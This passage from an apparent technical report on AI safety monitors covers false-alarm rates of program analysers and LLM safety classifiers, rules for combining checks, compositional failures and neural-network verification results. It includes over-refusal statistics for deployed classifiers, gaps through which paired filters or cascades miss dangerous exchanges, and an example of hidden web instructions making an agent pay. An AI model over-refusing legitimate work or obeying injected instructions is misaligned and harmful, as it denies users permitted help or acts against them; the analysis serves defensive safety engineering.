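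### What programmers would put up with

Companies that sell or run program analysers have long experience of how people respond to false alarms. They usually use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, rather than the share of safe cases that raise an alarm. By that measure, the monitor in the opening example has a rate of 99.9%.

Coverity sells a deliberately unsound bug-finding tool, which had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the company's account of its experience, people ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones when more than about 30% of reports are false. Users who distrust the tool then dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed for less than 20% false reports in its established checks. It also found that the first few reports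 matter far more than the rest, and that perhaps three false ones at the start are enough to turn people against the tool.

Some alarms that users called false pointed to real errors. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. For many years Coverity gave up on looking for timing errors in parallel programs, because they were harder to explain to users than to find.

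Google counts an alarm as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing about it, even if the bug is real. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop a program from compiling, and a rate below 10% in comments shown during code review. Reviewers can mark a comment "Not useful", and if a check's rate exceeds 10%, Google switches it off until its author improves it.

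Google arrived at these limits after three failed attempts to introduce a tool called FindBugs. The first, in 2006, put nightly results on a web page that few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them but fixed only 640. The third attempt posted warnings during code review, and developers lost confidence in the tool because too many of the warnings weren't useful to them. By 2018 the replacement system received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, compared with more than 5,000 requests to fix a problem it had flagged.

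Whether programmers act on alarms depends on when they see them, as well as on how many are false. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes an analyser, Infer, that at first ran every night and listed the problems it found. Its developers believed that fewer than 20% were false, and they assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers best placed to fix them, but almost nobody did. When the same analysis reported problems during code review, programmers fixed more than 70%. They were already thinking about that code and had usually just introduced the problem. Facebook also accepts more false alarms when the possible bug threatens security or privacy, which is consistent with the inequality above.

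Even a tolerable rate of false alarms can get worse over time. Reid (2020), in *False positives over time*, summarises a point by Andy Chou, a co-founder of Coverity, that developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms in place. If a tool reports 80 real defects and 20 false alarms, and developers fix 60 of the real defects, half of the next report will be false alarms.

These limits are extremely strict in the opening example, which has ten dangerous runs a day among almost a million safe ones. To keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms, a monitor that catches all ten could raise only one false alarm a day. Coverity's 30% limit would allow four. If a monitor's alarms go to people, it has to come close to these limits, or people will probably start ignoring it.

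Coverity could reduce false alarms by skipping code that was hard to analyse, but it would miss any bugs there. Astrée's designers could not skip code and still prove that no errors were missed, so they restricted the kind of program it analysed. This reduced imprecision, the first cause of false alarms, and it worked because division by zero is unambiguous and the analyser could read the whole program. A neural network monitor built for one model and one narrow task could benefit from the same approach, but a monitor for a general-purpose chatbot has no such narrow range of cases.

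### Refusal rates of deployed classifiers

The most detailed recent figures come from filters on language models, which developers train on examples without proving that they catch every dangerous case. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of their filter on real traffic. The "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question, while the older system judged them separately. The compute figures are relative to the older system.

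| System | Queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The figure for the last system comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, with the filter running in the background. The paper's headline comparison is with the 0.38% refusal rate that an earlier paper reported in 2025 for the first generation of these classifiers. This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table, where the last system refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The last system's main advantage is that it needs much less computation, and it also resists attacks better.

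A refusal rate slightly overstates the false alarm rate because some refusals are justified. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 refusals. If ten of the queries were dangerous and the filter caught them all, 2% of the refusals would be justified. That share is about twenty times higher than for the monitor in the opening example, but the filter isn't guaranteed to catch every dangerous query. Testers found one serious way around it in about 198,000 attempts. A sound check would have to refuse every query it could not prove safe, so its refusal rate is unlikely to be as low.

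Fable 5's classifiers interrupt users more often. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries.

The biology safeguard was specified to cover much more than the harm it was meant to prevent. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. To release the model quickly, it deliberately covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about lab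 results, symptoms and schoolwork were among those that triggered fewer fallbacks.

Other changes made false alarms more likely. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because that model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic still reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though more than for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 has a probe that reads its activations on every request, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026).

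An average false alarm rate can hide a complete block on some kinds of work. If 5% of a model's users work in one field and the filter stops all of them and nobody else, the overall rate is only 5%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) collects results from independent testers, in which fallback rates varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on one called ProgramBench. In a milder case, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer who publishes a false alarm rate should break it down by type of user and task.

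### When blocking does harm

The false alarms discussed so far waste time or money, or cause inconvenience. Amer and colleagues argue that false alarms can also reduce safety, because the blocked material may include a warning or a remedy. A research assistant might withhold a hypothesis that would lead to a treatment, or a security tool might suppress an unfamiliar approach that would have revealed a weakness. The restriction could even block criticism that would expose its own defects. They present these as possibilities and do not report any actual cases.

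Amer and colleagues' theorem about undecidable rules does not show that any of the wrongly blocked outputs matters, so their argument uses it only conditionally. If a sound guard must also pass every permitted output whose absence could do harm, whichever output that turns out to be, then it would have to pass all permitted outputs. It would therefore be exact, which the theorem rules out for an undecidable rule. They acknowledge that a weaker demand may be enough, since several answers can serve the same need and a guard might only have to let one of them through.

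We can judge how serious the objection is from the opening example, where the monitor blocks 1,000 safe runs for each dangerous one. If one in 1,000 of those safe runs would have prevented a harm as great as a dangerous run causes, the monitor does as much harm as good. A fraction that high is hard to believe for a filter against weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it is quite plausible for a filter that refuses every question about drug overdoses, because many of the people asking are trying to prevent or treat one.

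The objection is much weaker when the fallback has little downside. When Cunningham's probe raises a false alarm and the second classifier clears it, the system withholds nothing. If a Fable 5 user's question about a blood test triggers the classifier, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. Opus 4.8 can answer most such questions well, which is roughly what the weaker demand requires.

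The objection still holds where only the stronger model can do the work. Anthropic tested models on predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A weaker model is a safe substitute because it lacks this ability, but that also means it cannot help the gene therapist. Anthropic responds by giving selected biology researchers access without the biology safeguards, but this does not help other researchers.

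Users cannot tell what they lost to a filter when they do not know what the answer would have been, so the operator has to check for them. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. Reviewing even a small random sample of blocked requests would give an estimate of how many were harmless and how many of those mattered to users.

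## Combining several conservative checks

A single monitor rarely covers every danger, and a sound one may stop too many safe runs. Engineers can address either problem by combining checks, but the two problems require opposite rules for combining them.

### Any alarm or all alarms

Suppose that each of n sound checks looks for a different danger. Write Sᵢ for the cases free of danger i and Aᵢ for the cases that check i accepts, so Aᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ. Under the any-alarm rule, the system raises an alarm whenever at least one check does. It accepts only what every check accepts, and

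A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ⊆ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

Every accepted case is therefore free of all n dangers.

The all-alarm rule is for several sound checks on the same danger. The system raises an alarm only when every check does, so it accepts whatever at least one check accepts. With S for the safe cases,

A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ ⊆ S,

because each Aᵢ lies inside S. If one sound check accepts a case, the case is safe, whatever the other checks do. A false alarm remains only where every check raises one. The two-box monitor for the network that computes y = |x| works this way. Each box alone causes false alarms on a quarter of the inputs from −1 to 1, but on different quarters, so the combination causes none.

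Both rules assume that every check's guarantee covers the input. If a check accepts an input outside its domain, that doesn't prove the input is safe. Under the all-alarm rule, each check must therefore raise an alarm on inputs outside its domain.

The all-alarm rule also fails if any one check can miss a dangerous input. In the tiny network with output max(0, 2x + 1), inputs above 4.5 were dangerous. The monitor with threshold 8 is sound, but the one with threshold 12 misses inputs between 4.5 and 5.5. An all-alarm combination of the two misses those inputs as well, even though the sound monitor raises an alarm on all of them. An any-alarm combination misses no dangerous inputs, because one sound check is enough, but it keeps all of that check's false alarms.

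Rules in between accept a case if at least k of the n checks accept it. If at most k − 1 checks are unsound, every case that passes was accepted by at least one sound check. Requiring two of three checks to accept therefore tolerates one unsound check, even if nobody knows which one it is.

| Rule for n checks on the same danger | Guaranteed sound if | Raises a false alarm when |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | at least one check is sound | at least one check does |
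| Accept on k votes | at most k − 1 checks are unsound | more than n − k checks do |
| All-alarm | every check is sound | every check does |

### Analyses that sharpen one another

Program analysers can avoid more false alarms by combining the bounds from several analyses than by combining only their verdicts. The two-input network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has outputs from 0 to 2. Interval analysis gives the range [0, 4], and zonotope analysis gives [−1, 3]. Suppose an output is dangerous below −0.5 or above 3.5. Both analyses raise an alarm, so the all-alarm rule does too. But the output must lie in both ranges, so it lies in [0, 3], which contains no dangerous value.

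In Patrick and Radhia Cousot's reduced product, after each operation the analyser intersects what its abstract domains have established and uses the result to tighten the description in each domain. Suppose the next layer applies another ReLU to this output. With the range [−1, 3], the unit would be unstable, and the zonotope would need a new symbol. But the intervals give a lower limit of 0, so the ReLU changes nothing and the zonotope loses no precision there.

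The intersection is sound only if both domains are. If a faulty rule leaves out a value that can occur, the intersection leaves it out too, so adding a sound analysis would not repair the incorrect GELU rule described earlier.

### How false alarms add up

Under the any-alarm rule, false alarms accumulate. If n checks raise false alarms independently, each at rate f, the chance of at least one on a safe case is

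1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Twenty checks with a 1% false alarm rate each have a combined rate of about 18%. The same formula applies to one check that runs many times. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step interrupts about 39% of safe runs of 500 steps. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.002% per step.

False alarms are rarely independent, since an unusual input tends to trigger several checks at once. The union bound holds regardless:

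chance of at least one false alarm ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

Adding the individual false-alarm rates gives an upper bound on the total rate, which is 20% for the twenty checks and 50% for the 500 steps. The total reaches this bound if no two false alarms ever coincide. If the twenty checks always raise their false alarms together, the total is only 1%.

Dependence has the opposite effect under the all-alarm rule. Suppose two checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of safe cases. If they are independent, both raise a false alarm on only 0.01% of safe cases, but if their false alarms coincide, the rate stays at 1%. Checks that read the same activations will inevitably share some false alarms, because no sound check can accept a safe case whose activations match those of a dangerous one. A check that reads another layer might accept that safe case.

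### Cascades

A 39% chance of interruption is intolerable if an alarm ends the run, but much less serious if it only sends one step to a second check. In a cascade, a cheap, coarse check examines every case and passes its alarms to a more expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁ and raises an alarm on a fraction a of cases, and the expensive one costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + a·c₂.

With c₂ = 1,000c₁ and a = 2%, the average is 21c₁. The verdicts are the same as those from running both checks on every case under the all-alarm rule.

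For the combined check to be sound, any stage that can cancel an alarm must itself be sound, including a human reviewer. In Anthropic's cascade, a second classifier can clear the probe's alarms, so the system could miss dangerous exchanges even if the probe never did. A stage that can only add alarms creates no new misses, however unreliable it is.

Verifiers use the same idea when they replace a network with a smaller one. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges units so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. For example, if x ranges from 0 to 1, the output ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x) is at most 5. Merging the two units by keeping the larger weight and counting the result twice gives 2·ReLU(3x), which is at most 6. If outputs above 7 are dangerous, the smaller network is enough to prove the original safe.

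If the limit is 5.5, the smaller network appears dangerous at x = 1. The verifier then runs the original network on that input and gets 5, so the alarm was false. It splits some of the merged units and tries again. Each attempt may cancel the alarm only with a proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the rule that justifies such a proof. The coarser network, which has more units merged, can produce every output the finer one can, so if the coarser one has no dangerous output, neither does the finer one.

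### Over-approximations that grow at each step

When an analyser works through layers or through time, it uses the over-approximation from one step as the starting set for the next, so errors can grow quickly. Suppose a system's state is a point in a square centred on the origin, and each step rotates the square by 45 degrees. The rotated square stands on one corner, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this box, including corners that no state can reach. After eight steps, every point is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

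Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse, because the analyser draws a new box more often. One full turn in steps of one degree widens the box by a factor of (cos 1° + sin 1°)³⁶⁰, or about 480.

A zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly, so it avoids the problem here, but its errors at unstable ReLUs still build up as networks get deeper.

When a monitor reads actual values, errors accumulate only from the latest reading onwards. The verified-region monitor reads the values at one layer, and the spacecraft monitor reads them at every time step.

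### Assumptions that must not go in circles

The assume-guarantee argument behind the verified-region monitor also works for larger systems, where engineers verify each component separately and show that the other components satisfy its assumptions.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies this to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops in time if the camera network reports red, and the contract for the network is that it reports red when the light is red. Together the contracts imply the safety property, and engineers can verify the brakes without analysing the network.

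The network's contract is hard to prove for all images, so the method groups labelled inputs into clusters and uses a solver to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a region around each cluster. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the solver proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them, the proof excluded every wrong answer, and in the other 52 it excluded only particular ones. The guarantee for the whole system covers only inputs in such regions. It also requires every input in a region to have the same correct answer, which is an assumption based on the labelled examples. If a region around images of red lights also contained a green one, the solver would prove that the network classifies the green light as red.

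Circular assumptions are more dangerous because every individual proof can be correct. Suppose one component outputs x, another outputs y, and each copies the other's output. The first satisfies "if y is 0, then x is 0", and the second satisfies "if x is 0, then y is 0", but both outputs can still be 1. Similarly, a language model's input and output filters can both let a harmful exchange through if each is designed to pass doubtful cases on the assumption that the other will block the dangerous ones.

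Circular reasoning between components can be valid if it proceeds step by step through time. Suppose two outputs start at 0 and each component copies the other's previous value. If both outputs are 0 at one step, they are 0 at the next, so they are always 0. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu note that circular rules need an inductive argument of this kind, over time, over the formulas to be proved, or both. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), a component may rely on its assumption at every step but must meet its guarantee at every step. An engineer can prove such a contract by finding a condition that holds at the start and still holds after each step.

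Contracts can also fail where components meet. If a perception network reports distance in feet and the controller reads it as metres, both can satisfy their contracts and the car can still crash. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore calls for verifying separately that each interface preserves the meaning of what passes through it. Engineers can then replace a learned component without verifying the whole system again, provided the new version meets the same obligations. This could save much work, because developers retrain networks often.

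### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Some properties can hold for every component and still fail for the whole system. The classical example is noninterference, which requires that secret activity has no effect on what the public can see. For systems that make random choices, the usual version is generalized noninterference. It requires that, for any possible run and any change to its secret inputs, some possible run has the changed secret inputs and the same public events. The secret outputs may differ.

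In one example, two components can send and receive secret messages, and each may also send meaningless ones at random. When a public stop signal arrives, each announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. On its own, a component reveals nothing about the messages it received, because if it had received one more, it could have sent one more meaningless message and made the same announcement.

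Suppose the components are connected so that each instantly receives what the other sends, and an outside user can send secret messages to one of them. Both components count every message that passes between them, so their announcements differ exactly when the outside user has sent an odd number of messages. The public therefore learns one bit about secret activity, although neither component leaks anything on its own.

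*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines this kind of failure, and *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why ordinary composition rules do not prevent it. A rule such as "never divide by zero" applies to each run separately, so removing some of a system's possible runs cannot break it. Generalized noninterference requires alternative runs to be possible, so removing runs can violate it. McLean starts with a secure system in which every combination of secret and public behaviour can occur. He then keeps only the runs in which the public output repeats the secret input, and the resulting system reveals the entire secret input. Connecting components also removes runs. In the earlier example, one component can no longer send an extra message without changing the other's count.

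The failure depends on feedback, where each component's output affects the other. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves that noninterference is preserved under composition without feedback, and gives a way to preserve it when there is feedback. Another solution is to require a stronger property of each component. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that one such property, restrictiveness, still holds when systems are connected.

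McLean's simpler alternative, separability, requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one. Separability still holds when systems are connected in a feedback loop, but it also forbids public events from affecting secret ones, so a system could not record public activity in a secret audit log. Zakinthinos and Lee's "perfect security property", from *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997), allows such a log. They prove that the property still holds when systems are composed, and that any weaker property lets some information flow from secret users to public ones.

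Researchers are still working out which versions of noninterference are preserved in more realistic models. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) studies systems that combine probabilities with unpredictable choices. Only some versions still hold when components run in parallel, and for two of them the proof requires that the components coordinate only through public actions. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends assume-guarantee contracts to rules about information flow, so engineers can derive which rules a combined system satisfies from those its parts satisfy.

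### Agents that are safe only on their own

Groups of AI agents can become unsafe in a simpler way. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but cannot read the records. Together they can leak a record, although neither could do so alone. The any-alarm rule does not protect against this if each check covers only an agent working alone, because the combination is outside the domain of both checks.

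Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can obtain that one". To find everything an agent can reach, a program starts with the agent's capabilities and keeps adding whatever the rules allow until nothing changes. If cl(A) is the result for a set A, then

cl(A) ∪ cl(B) ⊆ cl(A ∪ B),

and the right-hand side can be larger when a rule needs one capability from each agent. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step with several joint prerequisites. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to harm.

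The remedy is to run the calculation on the combined capabilities of all the agents. This is fast, and it misses no forbidden capability if the list of rules is complete. Completing the list is hard, because it must cover everything a language model could do with two tools.

Franco and Gershenson also argue that agents can each be provably safe alone but unsafe as a group. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes the same problem within a single agent. Developers may approve each change to its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and still end up with an unsafe combination. For instance, one change might let the agent read web pages and another make payments. Instructions hidden on a page could then cause the agent to make a payment.

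### Combining proofs with tests

Where no one can prove a component's contract, engineers can estimate how often it holds. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such estimates with proofs. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, the union bound implies that both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

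The combined bound holds even if the failures are not independent. The estimates are somewhat uncertain, and if the tests behind them are independent, the confidence in the combined bound is the product of the two confidence levels.

In the main example, an emergency braking system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera network. If the radar and laser readings are both within a given error of the true distance, the median is too, because at least two of the three readings lie in that range. Taking the median is the numerical counterpart of accepting on two votes out of three. The camera network has no guarantee, but the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser both apply in 35% of the simulated conditions, so the tool needs no tests there and uses all of them on the other 65%.

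After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Eight hours of whole-system testing gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

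Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use a statistical method to choose which agents to combine. Their algorithm searches the possible chains of agents for one with a low value-at-risk, the loss that the chain exceeds only with a chosen small probability. This accounts for rare failures better than an average would, but it still permits them.

Vin and colleagues' bounds also permit failures. For the braking system, the car could still come too close in up to 5.41% of simulated runs. The bounds apply only to the simulated system and assume that the manufacturers' guarantees are true.

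## Applying the analysis to larger networks

Engineers fall back on testing when they cannot verify a component, so it matters how large a network they can verify. The best evidence of this comes from an annual competition between verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026.

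Thirteen tools took part. Each case consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool could report that the condition holds for every input in the set, produce an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or stop without an answer. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, most of them with one graphics card. They group related cases into benchmarks, and the time limits within a benchmark are meant to add up to at most six hours. A benchmark of 200 cases therefore allows about 100 seconds for each.

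A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up scores zero, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. On one benchmark with well-hidden counterexamples, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 59 of the 60 cases correctly and one wrongly, for 440 points. Another tool, Vibecheck, answered 53 correctly, gave up on seven, and won that benchmark with 530 points. A false claim of danger carries the same penalty as a false claim of safety, although only a false claim of safety could make a monitor miss a dangerous case.

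The winner combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers made it in two months by having Claude Code write the program. A deliberately minimal entry that computes linear bounds but never splits a case proved only 544, so splitting probably accounts for much of the winner's lead over it. The 94% somewhat overstates how well the winner handles larger networks, because almost a third of the cases concern very small networks that classify sentences.

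Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition's organisers do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool claims safety. They detect a false safety claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. Its author describes its safety claims as unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct.

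This weakness affects the results of a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 cases in a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. ACT took about a second per case, and the next best tool proved only 123 cases. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so false claims of proof would probably go unnoticed. On another benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers in seven of the eight cases that had counterexamples. The next best tool's 123 proofs are therefore a safer measure of what the field can do.

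### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). The winner proved all 18 VGG16 cases. It proved only 61.5% of the cases for the two vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters each, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG16. The transformers have two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

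The table gives the share of cases that α,β-CROWN settled as either safe or unsafe in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
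| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% | 100% |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

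Part of the contrast comes from how the designers chose the cases. They removed transformer cases that a simple linear-bound method could easily prove, but kept easy VGG16 cases in which only a few selected pixels change. The winner took 9 to 26 seconds on each of 15 VGG16 cases but about 18 minutes on each of the other three, close to the average limit of 20 minutes.

The size of the input set affects how many units are unstable, meaning that their ReLU inputs can be either negative or positive. In the network that computes y = |x| from ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), both units are unstable when x ranges over [−1, 1]. When x ranges over [0.2, 0.4] in the same network, neither unit is unstable, and plain intervals give the exact output range.

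The first layer of VGG16 has about 3.2 million units, but each takes input from only a 3-by-3 patch of the image, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them. All the others keep a fixed value. The change spreads to more units in later layers, but the analyser starts with very little uncertainty.

Bounds become looser with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. If each layer made the bounds 1.5 times wider than necessary, they would be about 650 times too wide after 16 layers. Wider bounds also make more units unstable, so branch and bound must check more cases.

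When a network has few inputs, an analyser can split the input set instead. Cutting each of two input ranges into 100 parts gives 10,000 small problems, whereas cutting each of 3,072 ranges in half gives 2³⁰⁷². The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, yet the winner took less than 8 seconds on each case with the largest of them. Having only two inputs helps to explain this speed, and many of their weights are also zero.

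A benchmark called Relusplitter shows the effect of unstable units directly. Its designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more of them. One way to do this starts with a unit whose input v always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply v. The expression

2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v)

also equals v, but it contains two unstable units. At v = 2, linear bounds allow this expression to be as high as 2.5. The two leading tools still settled all 120 cases in this benchmark, which include some original networks, but another tool settled only 27.5%.

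Transformers add a further difficulty because they multiply computed values together and use exponentials. A ReLU splits into two linear pieces, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs, but no finite number of splits makes these other operations linear. The analyser therefore has to keep splitting until its approximations are good enough.

The same considerations apply to the offline proof behind the verified-region monitor. To keep false alarms low, the monitor's region V has to contain most of the activations that safe inputs produce, so V is usually much larger than the neighborhood of a single image.

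### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13 and the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, while the choice of hardware stayed the same. The clearest gain was on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where the winner's share rose by more than 15 percentage points. The cases differ between the years, so the one-point changes for TinyImageNet and the vision transformers may be due to chance.

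The field is getting better at verifying networks, but the networks it verifies have stayed roughly the same size. VGG16 has been a benchmark since 2022 and is still the largest network in the competition. On the vision transformers, the winner made no measurable progress in a year. This is discouraging for efforts to verify language models, which have many more layers and parameters.

The most promising change may be a new specification format that allows conditions involving several runs of one network, or several networks at once. A verifier needs this ability to rule out dangers such as leaking a secret, which can only be detected by comparing two runs. A new benchmark also compares two runs, to test whether the collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 cases.

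### What the tools prove

Most image benchmarks test local robustness. The verifier takes one correctly classified image and allows every colour value to change by up to a small amount ε. It then has to prove that no combination of changes alters the network's answer. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one brightness step, usually too small to see.

Even this covers far more images than testing could. With ε = 2/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five levels, so the set around one image contains up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. But the sets around all 10,000 test images together contain less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the possible images of that size. A photograph of the same object taken from a slightly different angle usually falls outside the proofs, because many of its values differ by more than two steps.

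Local robustness is also a weak form of safety. It guarantees that tiny changes to the input cannot alter an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, an autonomous car that consistently fails to recognise a pedestrian is robust in this sense.

Some benchmarks have conditions closer to a real danger. The collision-avoidance properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Another group, on safety certificates for control systems, requires a proof over the whole bounded state space, and its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. In practice, the tools can prove a condition over wide ranges of a few inputs or tiny ranges of thousands of inputs, but seldom over wide ranges when there are thousands of inputs.

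Some researchers avoid this problem by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, the generator draws a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier analyses both networks together, so it has only five inputs to consider. The winning verifier settled 20 of the 21 cases, 12 of them with counterexamples. This method can define a domain such as "images of a vehicle ahead", but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw.

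The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar idea to sentences. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises certain medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generate variations of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the variations, and ask whether the network gives the right answer throughout the box. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

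### Training a network so that its bounds stay tight

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can often alter the answer of a network trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training helps by searching for the most damaging change to each training image and training the network to resist it. But the search can miss a worse change, so adversarial training gives no guarantee.

For each training image, certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of allowed changes. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst result that the bounds permit. This result is at least as bad as any the network can produce under those changes, so if the bounds show that the right answer always wins, the network is robust to all the allowed changes to that image.

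Suppose two units both output x, and the network computes 10 times the first minus 9 times the second, which equals x. If x is between −0.1 and 0.1, so is the result, but interval analysis gives a range from −1.9 to 1.9 because it ignores that the two outputs are always equal. Certified training penalises this wide range and so favours smaller weights that do not rely on cancellation.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare the leading methods. All of them use intervals, which give the best results in training even though they are among the loosest bounds. One of the best methods, MTL-IBP, minimises the weighted sum

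α · (loss from the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on the worst image found by search).

The interval term overestimates the worst possible loss, and the search term underestimates it. A larger α generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Including the search term does not make verification unsound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. The table shows strong recent results. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10.

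| Images and largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 of the brightness range | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

Common networks with ordinary training reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points when it certifies against changes of two brightness steps, and by about 38 points for changes of eight. At eight steps, the network misclassifies about 43% of photographs in only ten classes, so it has few uses even if it is robust.

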